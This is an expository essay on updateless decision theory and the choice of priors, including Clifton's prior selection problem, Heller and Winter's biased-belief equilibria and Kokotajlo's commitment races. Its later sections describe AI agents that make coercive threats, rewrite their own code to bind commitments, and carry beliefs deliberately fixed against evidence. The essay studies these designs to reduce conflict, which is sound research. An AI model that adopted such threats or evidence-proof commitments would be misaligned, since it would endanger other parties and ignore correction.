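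A referee who treats beliefs as input could remove Lizard World from the prior, and the agent would then average $4,950. But the new prior already includes the fact that the agent is on Earth, which the original agent had to find out. If beliefs are part of the code, the agent that fears losing the lizards' reward does badly on Earth and very well in Lizard World. To combine the two results into one score, the referee would need another prior to decide how much each world counts.

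### One coin, every week

Theorists who say that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging usually assume that the agent's prior matches the story. Demski thinks a realistic account would need to assume three things: the agent has lived for some time and learned about the world, it has good evidence that it is facing this problem, and nothing else in its prior would change its choice. The third assumption fails in Lizard World.

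He also gives a case without lizards. Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails. By the agent's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so a UDT agent pays $5,200 a year forever.

Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel like fools by the hundredth week, and more so if Omega had used a binary digit of π instead of a coin. Some readers were unmoved, and one thought the example was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and that Lizard World is a better argument.

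In both examples, the agent knows a fact that never determines what it does. Demski states two conditions that would prevent this. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what P₀ would become if the agent updated it on its first n observations.

- *Learning-UDT:* for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ.
- *Eventual Learning:* at time t, the agent follows UDT with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

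Suppose an agent following Eventual Learning uses its original prior for the first 52 weeks, and after that uses the updated beliefs it would have had 52 weeks earlier. It learns in week 1 how the coin landed, but it pays Omega 52 times and stops only in week 53, when the probabilities it uses first reflect the result. If its original prior included Lizard World, it refuses to pay during the first year and then stops giving weight to Lizard World in the same way. After that, it would pay if Omega tossed a new coin each week, because its year-old beliefs still give each new coin a 50% chance of heads.

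Learning-UDT requires more, because the agent's later decisions have to be right by P₀ as well as by P₁, P₂ and so on. This is impossible in the weekly mugging, where paying every week is right by P₀ but never paying is right by P₁, which includes the result of the toss. An agent could meet the condition only if its environment, or at least its prior, didn't link one possible world to another forever. Demski leaves open whether there is a prior that is broad enough to learn from but always avoids such links.

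He doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy Eventual Learning. Under his definition, even an agent that immediately updates on everything satisfies it, and such an agent never pays Omega. A slower agent pays for a while, but how long depends on f, which somebody has to choose. Martín Soto objects that this only spreads the choice between updating and not updating over several occasions. On each occasion, the agent either updates and loses what it could have gained by not updating, or doesn't update and remains stuck with its prior. Vanessa Kosoy agrees that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. She would have agents keep their prior for physical facts such as coin tosses and learn from experience about logical facts such as the digits of π.

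### Letting the prior change

Demski has suggested including the prior in the agent's subjective state, next to its current beliefs. A referee could then give a UDT procedure its prior, just as they give an EDT procedure its credences, and use the same procedure for every problem. But the state at a later decision might contain a different prior, in which case we need a rule for when the prior may change. If the prior never changes, the agent behaves like an ordinary UDT agent.

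In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose such a rule for agents that haven't thought of everything. When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, instead of sticking to its old plan as a closed-minded agent would.

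They illustrate the difference with a game of chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice plans to drive straight on whatever happens, because she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Instead, the predictor drives straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors never swerve. She loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves, and nothing if she drives on and the predictor swerves. Her plan is therefore bad if such predictors have more than a 10% probability under her revised prior. At 50%, driving on has an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

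An ordinary predictor could exploit this by driving straight at her to give her the idea. An open-minded Alice loses 1 against that predictor, while a closed-minded Alice loses nothing. Macé and colleagues still prefer open-mindedness, because they think it is worse for an agent to follow a plan it now considers a mistake.

Another approach treats the prior as the outcome of a negotiation between possible worlds. In Demski's toy example, Omega visits five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth if the coin landed heads and its final wealth if it landed tails. Paying twice gives the highest product, 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, compared with 4,200,000 for paying once and 6,100,000 for paying three times. Paying all five times, as a UDT agent would if every dollar were worth the same to it, would leave nothing in the tails world and make the product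 zero.

*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this idea into a definition. Demski divides the prior into hypotheses and measures how much a policy would gain under each one, compared with ordinary updating. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the product of these gains. The result depends on the division. The agent pays the mugger if heads and tails belong to one hypothesis, but keeps its $100 if they are separate hypotheses, because there is then nothing to gain under tails. The agent no longer needs the right weights on the hypotheses, but it still needs the right division, which is as much a part of the agent as the prior was.

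### "An agent has no choice but to trust its own prior"

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* presents the opposing case through an imagined opponent, who says that a UDT agent gives up money in one world only when it expects to gain more in another. The opponent adds that anyone who calls Lizard World silly is using a different prior. The agent's own prior is, in the opponent's view, the most accurate description of reality it can give, and refusing Omega is correct by that prior.

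The opponent also cites work by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, according to which an agent that judges sets of beliefs by how useful they will be for its later decisions tends to rate its own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write out in full. Alice can trust Bob's beliefs more than her own because he is better informed, even if she doesn't know exactly what they are. An agent can trust its own future beliefs in the same way.

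The opponent also argues that updating gives an agent a reason to modify itself. Suppose that an updating agent learns today that Omega will toss a coin tomorrow and play the usual game. Today the agent expects to gain $4,950 from being someone who will pay, but if the coin lands tails tomorrow, it will refuse. It would therefore give up almost $4,950 today to rewrite its code so that it pays. A theory looks unstable if the agents who follow it want to replace it.

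When Demski wrote the dialogue, he knew of no proof that UDT agents don't also want to rewrite themselves. A year later, Demski and colleagues proved that they don't, under certain assumptions. They say a property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it over time. Their simplest theorem assumes that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent's own code, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two are equally good, so a UDT agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

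They find this proof unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later self. They also prove a version for agents that choose one action at a time. This version needs stronger assumptions, including that the agent can tell how good its best move will be before it knows what the move is.

All these values are expectations under the agent's own prior, so the simplest theorem also covers the agent that refuses Omega because of the lizards. If only outward behaviour matters in its prior, the agent won't want to change. The theorem therefore answers the objection that the agent is unstable, but it can't show that the agent's prior is any good. The theorem also doesn't apply if an agent's prior includes lizards that reward it for rewriting its code, because then outward behaviour isn't all that matters.

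Demski's opponent makes a concession when asked which prior to build into an AI that follows UDT and knows exactly what humans value. The opponent would give it our own prior, but we don't know exactly what that is. Suppose there are two candidates, and using the wrong one would lead to disaster. If the AI could work out which was ours, we would want it to do so and then use that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position as this AI, because they are still working out which prior to use.

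Vladimir Slepnev objected that ordinary UDT can already handle this kind of learning, since its policy can depend on what the AI finds out. Demski answered with an example about values. An AI gives equal probability to a universe where rainbows are valuable and one where puppies are. It will find out which universe it is in. Filling the rainbow universe with rainbows is worth 100, and filling the puppy universe with puppies is worth 90. Anything else is worth nothing. Slepnev is right about this case. But suppose each hypothesis also says that its favourite thing is just as valuable in the other universe. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". The expected values are then different:

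| Policy | Only the AI's own universe counts | Both universes count |
|---|---|---|
| Find out, then make what is valuable there | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

With nosy neighbours, the AI makes rainbows even after learning that it is in the puppy universe. Demski argues that the same thing can happen when an agent is trying to learn which prior is correct, and that it is hard to keep nosy-neighbour hypotheses out of a broad prior.

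### The prior as a measure of caring

Perhaps an updateless prior isn't a belief. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai considers four accounts of the weights an agent gives to possible worlds. The weights might be beliefs about which world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds the agent is in, or measures of how real each world is. Dai leans towards a fourth account, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

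Dai's reason is that every prior seems arbitrary. A prior is supposed to describe total ignorance, but anyone who writes one down has to put some information into it, such as the choice of universal Turing machine in a Solomonoff prior. Arbitrary beliefs are embarrassing, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Dai also thinks this account fits UDT well.

An agent's choice depends only on the product of each world's probability and the utility of what happens there. One UDT agent might give heads a prior of 0.5 and value a dollar equally in both worlds. Another might give heads a prior of 0.01 and value a dollar 99 times as much in the heads world. They make the same choice in every coin game of this kind. If the agents updated, evidence about the coin would change their probabilities but not their values, and their choices could differ. UDT agents never update, so their choices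 don't reveal which part of the product is belief and which is value.

If Dai is right, the agent that refuses Omega because of Lizard World hasn't made a mistake. It cares about Lizard World as much as about Earth, and it gives up money on Earth for a greater reward in Lizard World. A referee who removed Lizard World from its prior would be changing what it wants, and one who counted only its dollars on Earth would be scoring it on a goal it doesn't have. The prior would then be one of the agent's goals, rather than a belief that the problem should supply or part of the method by which the agent chooses, and two UDT agents with different priors would have different goals.

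One commenter objected that if priors are a matter of taste, people should adopt whichever prior suits them, for example one that counts only the worlds where everything turns out well. Dai answered that people can't choose what they care about, just as they don't give everything infinite utility to make themselves happy. He asked the commenter to imagine a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If the commenter still wouldn't put all his money into lottery tickets, then perhaps he already cares more about simple, orderly worlds. The commenter called this a good point but added that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger, and it hadn't worked. Dai admits that his account may only move a hard problem into ethics, where it might never be solved.

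An example in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) is awkward for the view that priors are merely subjective. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room, he seems to be wrong, not just to have unusual tastes. But Matolcsi can't find a formal prior that would prove the friend wrong, because a program for a universe with Bigfoot next door is very short on a suitably odd universal Turing machine.

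Matolcsi also shows how hard it is to measure beliefs separately from values. Suppose we want to know whether someone gives hyperinflation more than a 10% chance, so we offer them a choice between one dollar if it doesn't happen and ten dollars if it does. Ten dollars buys very little during hyperinflation, so their choice depends on what they think the money will be worth.

Dai has since become less sure of his own account. In a 2024 reply to Demski, he wrote that he wasn't sure the prior is subjective, and that finding out what our priors are and should be is part of philosophy. Demski thinks there must be some standard for priors besides accuracy, since every coin lands one way or the other and no coin is "really fair". He suggests calling a coin fair if it belongs naturally to a series of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no other pattern that he could exploit. By that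 standard, a prior of 0.005 for heads is a mistake. But we can't use the standard to explain what is wrong with giving Lizard World a 50% chance, because there is no series of worlds in which to measure how often it occurs.

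## Should a designer choose an agent's beliefs as a move in the game?

A UDT agent takes its prior as given, but whoever builds the agent has to choose one. If beliefs are part of the code, the designer can choose them for their effect on other players as well as for their accuracy. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that the theory of program games is already framed from the designer's point of view. It is about which program a rational designer would submit, and so avoids the question of how the program itself should reason.

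### Learning algorithms as moves

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton 2020) models a world in which several AI developers, called principals, each deploy an agent. Each principal picks a learning algorithm, which is a function from everything the agent has observed to its next action. The algorithm might estimate a model of the world, including the other agents, and use it to plan. A principal that chooses an algorithm therefore also chooses how its agent will form credences.

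A principal's payoff is the long-run reward its agent gets when playing against the other agents. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its principal values, so any problems come from the game rather than from a badly specified goal. A set of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if no principal would get a higher payoff by changing only its own algorithm.

Such games usually have many equilibria. In Clifton's lopsided version of chicken, which is repeated forever, the players earn average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5 if they take turns giving way. Another schedule gives both players the same average. If one developer trained its agents to follow the first schedule and another chose the second, agents from the same developer would do well together, but agents from different developers could keep crashing.

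Even if the principals agree on what is fair, their agents may have private information, and game theorists usually analyse such games with *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. Each player has a type, which represents what only that player knows. A strategy assigns an action, or a random mixture of actions, to each type the player might be. The strategies are in equilibrium if every type of every player does as well as it can on average, given the other players' strategies and the probabilities of their types.

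The standard definition assumes that all players take those probabilities from a *common prior*. They start with the same probabilities for everyone's types, and their beliefs differ later only because each player knows its own type. Clifton sees no reason to expect this of agents from different developers, or to expect each agent to know the other's prior. He calls the problem of getting the agents to share a prior the *prior selection problem*.

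### A threat based on a wrong guess

In Clifton's example, an agent called Threatener tells another, called Target, to hand over resources or suffer something terrible. Target can't tell whether Threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Suppose an uncommitted Threatener loses nothing by bluffing, so hearing the threat isn't evidence of a commitment.

Let giving in cost Target 10, and let an executed threat cost it 100. If Target's credence that Threatener is committed is q, refusing has an expected cost of 100q. Target therefore gives in if q is above 0.1. Let Threatener gain 10 if Target gives in and lose 50 if it has to carry out the threat. A committed Threatener makes the threat only if it expects Target to give in, so its decision depends on its guess about q:

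| Target's credence | Threatener's guess | Result | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Target gives in | −10 | +10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | Target refuses and Threatener carries out the threat | −100 | −50 |

In the last row, Threatener thinks that Target would expect to lose 20 by refusing. Target actually expects to lose 5, so it refuses, and both end up with their worst result. Each agent has chosen correctly given its own beliefs.

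A common prior rules out this row, because Threatener's guess then equals Target's credence. If both use 0.2, Target gives in. If both use 0.05, a committed Threatener foresees the refusal and makes no threat. The shared credence doesn't have to be accurate. Even if half of all Threateners were committed, two agents that shared a credence of 0.05 would avoid an executed threat.

However, Target would prefer a shared prior of 0.05, under which it loses nothing, and Threatener would prefer 0.2, under which it gains 10. So in agreeing on a prior, the principals are also bargaining over who gets the 10.

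### Agreeing on a credence

Clifton's most ambitious remedy is for the principals to design their agents together, so that the agents always form the same credences from public information. A more modest remedy is to agree in advance on a method for high-stakes encounters only.

Averaging the agents' reported credences wouldn't be enough. Reports of 0.2 and 0.05 average to 0.125, which is just high enough to make Target give in, so Target has a reason to report less than it believes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* mentions the same obstacle in bargaining generally, where posturing may keep players from revealing their true beliefs.

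Clifton suggests that the principals agree instead on a loss function, a formula for how badly a credence fits the data that both agents have seen. Both agents then adopt the credence with the lowest loss. Suppose they have both seen 50 earlier threats, 10 of which came from committed agents. If the loss is the total squared difference between the credence and each result, counted as 1 for a committed agent and 0 otherwise, the best-fitting credence is 10/50, or 0.2. A formula that gave more weight to recent cases might produce a different credence. The principals have to agree on the formula before they know which of them it will favour, or they will argue about it as they would have argued about the credence.

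He leaves open how an agent would decide, in a particular encounter, to use the agreed method. Agents might do so because they worry about having guessed wrong. Suppose Threatener thinks there is a 70% chance that Target will give in. Threatening then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8, so Threatener would rather say nothing. With an agreed credence of 0.2, Threatener could count on getting 10, so it would welcome the agreement, but Target would not.

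### Knowing the other player

A commenter on the post *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* thought that talk of priors made the problem sound deeper than it is. On this view, the problem is simply that the agents don't know who their partner is. Principals who could coordinate fully would build one agent instead of two, or give two agents matching priors. It might even be enough for one agent to know the other, since Threatener makes no threat if it knows that Target's credence is 0.05.

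Clifton agreed that the principals could arrange for their agents to know the relevant facts about each other. Another commenter, Michael Dennis, replied that an agent can know a lot about its partner and still fail to coordinate. He also pointed out that agents without a common prior can have well-defined beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on without end. A common prior makes most of this hierarchy unnecessary. He thought designers sometimes need to agree on priors and sometimes need agents that can cope with disagreement.

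The objection is right about the threat, where one wrong guess causes the whole loss. But when agents can read each other, designers have a new reason to tamper with beliefs. Suppose that one Threatener in five really is committed. A Target with an accurate credence of 0.2 gives in and loses 10. A Target whose code fixes the credence at 0 never gives in, and a Threatener that reads the code doesn't threaten it. The false belief spares Target a loss of 10 against opponents that can read its code, but against a committed opponent that can't read it, Target loses 100 instead of 10.

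### False beliefs that pay

Economists have studied this kind of advantage among people. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, give each player a function that turns the opponent's real strategy into the strategy the player believes the opponent is using. Each player chooses the best response to the believed strategy, but payoffs depend on the real one. In a biased-belief equilibrium, neither player could do better with a different bias. Heller and Winter also require that when the opponent's strategy moves in one direction, the player never believes it moved in the other.

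They offer two ways to read the model. In the first, biases spread through a population because people copy those who do well. In the second, each player acts as a designer and appoints an agent with a chosen bias, and the agents see each other's biases before they play.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If a manager thinks the rival will produce y, the most profitable output is (1 − y)/2. When both managers have accurate beliefs, each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. Now suppose the first firm's owner appoints a manager who is convinced, whatever happens, that the rival will produce nothing. This manager produces 1/2. The second manager, who knows this, produces 1/4. The price is 1/4, so the first firm earns 1/8 and the second earns 1/16.

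If the second firm kept producing 1/4, the first manager could earn more by learning the truth. The best output would be 3/8, for a profit of 9/64, or about 0.141 instead of 0.125. But the second manager would see the change and respond, and the two firms would end up back at 1/3 each. So a referee who corrected the false belief would lower the first firm's profit from 1/8 to 1/9. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, correcting the doubting agent's prior raised its average payoff from $11,000 to $990,000.

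Both owners can try the same trick. These are the profits, with the first firm's listed first:

| | Second manager has accurate beliefs | Second manager believes the rival produces 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First manager has accurate beliefs | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| First manager believes the rival produces 0 | 1/8, 1/16 | 0, 0 |

If both managers are deluded, they produce 1/2 each and the price falls to zero. The owners are in effect playing a game of Chicken in which each chooses what their manager believes.

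Appointing two accurate managers is not an equilibrium, because either owner would gain by appointing a deluded one instead. But Heller and Winter find an equilibrium that still keeps both firms at 1/3. Each owner appoints a manager who believes that the rival will produce 1/3 and ignores any evidence to the contrary. These beliefs are true, and neither owner can gain by changing managers, because the rival would still produce 1/3. Two managers can therefore have the same true belief and differ in whether a rival can exploit them. The difference lies in what they would believe if the rival produced a different amount, which is part of how they form beliefs and doesn't appear in any credence they hold.

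Sometimes both players gain from their delusions. In another of Heller and Winter's examples, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street and compete on price. With accurate beliefs, each charges 1 and earns 1/2. Suppose each shopkeeper believes the other charges 3 when the other actually charges 2. The best response to 3 is 2, so both charge 2 and earn 1. The same bias leads each shopkeeper to match any moderate price cut, so undercutting wins no customers. The shops' extra profit comes from their customers, who pay twice as much.

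Biased beliefs don't help in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, because Heller and Winter's players, like CDT agents, defect whatever they expect the opponent to do. A designer could still change the outcome for an EDT agent by raising its credence that the two moves will match.

The other player also has to notice the bias. All of Heller and Winter's results hold if opponents usually notice it, and some hold even if opponents rarely do. Heller and Winter suggest that people reveal their biases by reading partisan newspapers, passionately following an ideology, or having a naive or narcissistic personality.

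### Fitting beliefs to a decision theory

Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, also wants designers to choose how agents form beliefs, but he isn't proposing to deceive the agents. He considers the objection that an agent's probabilities should just reflect reality as well as possible. He replies that people disagree about which probabilities best reflect reality for agents that forget things.

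He adapts the Sleeping Beauty puzzle from philosophy. Each car has an AI that takes over only in emergencies and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one emergency, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the AI takes over, how confident should it be that the driver is careful? Half the drivers are careful, which suggests 1/2. But only one emergency in three involves a careful driver, which suggests 1/3.

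To see why the answer may not matter, suppose the AI can hand back control early. This costs 1 each time if the driver is careless and gains some amount g if the driver is careful. The average result per car is g/2 − 1, because a careless driver costs 1 twice. Handing back control is therefore worthwhile if g is above 2. The decision theories calculate its value as follows:

| | g = 1.5 | g = 3 |
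|---|---|---|
| Actual average per car | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| CDT with credence 1/3 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| EDT with credence 1/2 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| CDT with credence 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| EDT with credence 1/3 | −0.83 | −0.33 |

A CDT agent counts only the loss from this decision. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of what it does in the driver's other emergency, so it counts the loss from a careless driver twice. The CDT agent chooses correctly with a credence of 1/3, and the EDT agent with a credence of 1/2. If they swap credences, the CDT agent hands back control when it shouldn't, and the EDT agent keeps control when it shouldn't.

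Conitzer therefore suggests that either theory of belief may work if the designer combines it with the right decision theory. The match isn't perfect, since he has shown elsewhere that in a slightly wider class of problems an EDT agent can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But the example is still a problem for a referee who treats beliefs as input, because both credences match a real frequency, and whichever one the referee gives to every agent will make one of the decision theories look bad.

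Conitzer considers whether a designer could do without beliefs and simply look for the policy that works best, but thinks that in complicated environments it helps enormously to keep forming beliefs separate from acting on them. Researchers already have good tools for each task. This gives the designer a practical reason to make beliefs a distinct part of the program, even when choosing both parts together.

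### Commitment races

A designer who fixes a belief in advance stops the agent from responding to what it learns. This can be an advantage, which tends to go to whoever does it first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and threaten anyone they expect to give in. In chicken, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees it.

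Which agent counts as "first" here depends on how much each has learned about the other when it decides, not on the time at which it decides. An agent that learns of an opponent's commitment adapts to it, so knowing about an opponent can reduce its bargaining power.

To put numbers on this, take the costs from Alice's game of chicken, 10 for a crash and 1 for swerving. A designer can build a stubborn driver, which always drives on, or an attentive one, which finds out what the other will do and responds. An attentive driver swerves for a stubborn one. Two attentive drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, so each loses 0.5 on average. If the designer gives a probability r that the other driver is stubborn, the expected values are

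stubborn: −10r

attentive: −r − 0.5(1 − r)

The stubborn design looks better than the attentive one if r is below about 0.053. At r = 0.04, their expected values are −0.40 and −0.52, respectively. If both designers start with r = 0.04, both build stubborn drivers, and the cars crash. Either designer could have avoided the crash by studying the other's plans first, but would then have had to build the driver that swerves.

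Commitments can also conflict when nobody means to bully anyone. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. They use different textbook formulas for a fair share, so when they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack. Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see this coming. He replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough to see the danger. He isn't certain the problem is big, but he expects AI systems to make commitments more easily than people, since a program can alter its own code. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he considers it lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it.

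Martín Soto argues that updateless agents don't escape the race, even though new information can't make them abandon a policy they think is best. However much an updateless agent learns about its opponent, its prior determines which facts will change its actions. Responding to the opponent's action lets it avoid crashes but leaves it open to exploitation, while ignoring that action prevents this exploitation but risks a crash. With a prior of r = 0.04, an updateless driver picks the stubborn policy and sticks to it even when it sees that the other car isn't going to swerve, so two such drivers crash. With r = 0.2, a driver picks the attentive policy.

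Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use doesn't help. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the opponent can influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent is still acting on its prior. Soto doesn't rule out that agents can get around this. They may find that most kinds of thinking are safe, but how soon they are willing to find out depends on their priors, which may differ between agents.

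Macé and colleagues had commitment races in mind when they proposed letting agents revise their priors. They worried that a race might push an early AI system to commit before it had thought of some important possibility.

Other researchers try to reduce the harm when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, studies changes to agents' bargaining strategies that leave everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, the designers of Threatener and Target might agree that their agents will bargain exactly as before, as if Target would lose 100 from an executed threat, but that any threat actually carried out will take a form that makes Target lose only 20. With credences of 0.2 and 0.05, Threatener still makes the threat and Target still refuses, but Target loses 20 instead of 100. The designers don't have to agree on a prior or on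 what is fair, but they do have to make the arrangement before either agent commits itself to something incompatible with it.

### Is a chosen belief still a belief?

One answer is that a designer should not, because beliefs are supposed to respond to evidence. The manager who thinks the rival produces nothing will produce 1/2 whatever the rival does. The owner could have got the same result by instructing the manager to produce 1/2, or by hiring a manager with accurate beliefs and paying a bonus of 1/4 for each unit produced. With the bonus, the manager would also produce 1/2, and the rival would again respond with 1/4. Heller and Winter note that earlier work on delegation used agents with unusual preferences where they use agents with unusual beliefs. If a false belief, an instruction and a bonus all lead to the same output, calling one of them a belief seems to add little.

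Whether the manager really holds the false belief matters outside the game. If offered a bet on the rival's output, a manager who really believes that the rival produces nothing will take it and lose. A manager who declines the bet but still produces 1/2 is following a strategy. So a designer who gives an agent a useful false belief has to choose between letting it affect all the agent's decisions, which may do harm elsewhere, and confining it to one game, where it works as a commitment. Heller and Winter propose a similar test for people. If people distort their beliefs for strategic reasons, they should predict a stranger's behaviour more accurately than that of their own opponent in the same role.

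The other answer is that where a belief came from doesn't matter, as long as the agent uses it as one. Target uses its credence of 0.05 to calculate expected utility, and it has no other estimate. People also get beliefs from their upbringing and temperament, and they still believe them. Clifton himself asks how anyone could change their beliefs without new evidence. He answers that there may be many reasonable priors, especially for an agent whose "beliefs" are some complicated property of a neural network. He thinks this is also especially likely for priors about other agents' private information, which is hard to learn from observation. A designer who picks one of those priors because it prevents conflict hasn't made the agent believe anything unreasonable. Some chosen beliefs even become true because agents hold them, as when two programs with matching credences cooperate because each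 expects the other to.

The second answer is convincing for Clifton's agents as long as the evidence leaves the question open and they keep learning from new evidence. If the public record later showed that half of all Threateners were committed, a Target that kept its credence at 0.05 would lose that defence. It would be in the manager's position, using as a credence a number in its code that no evidence can change.
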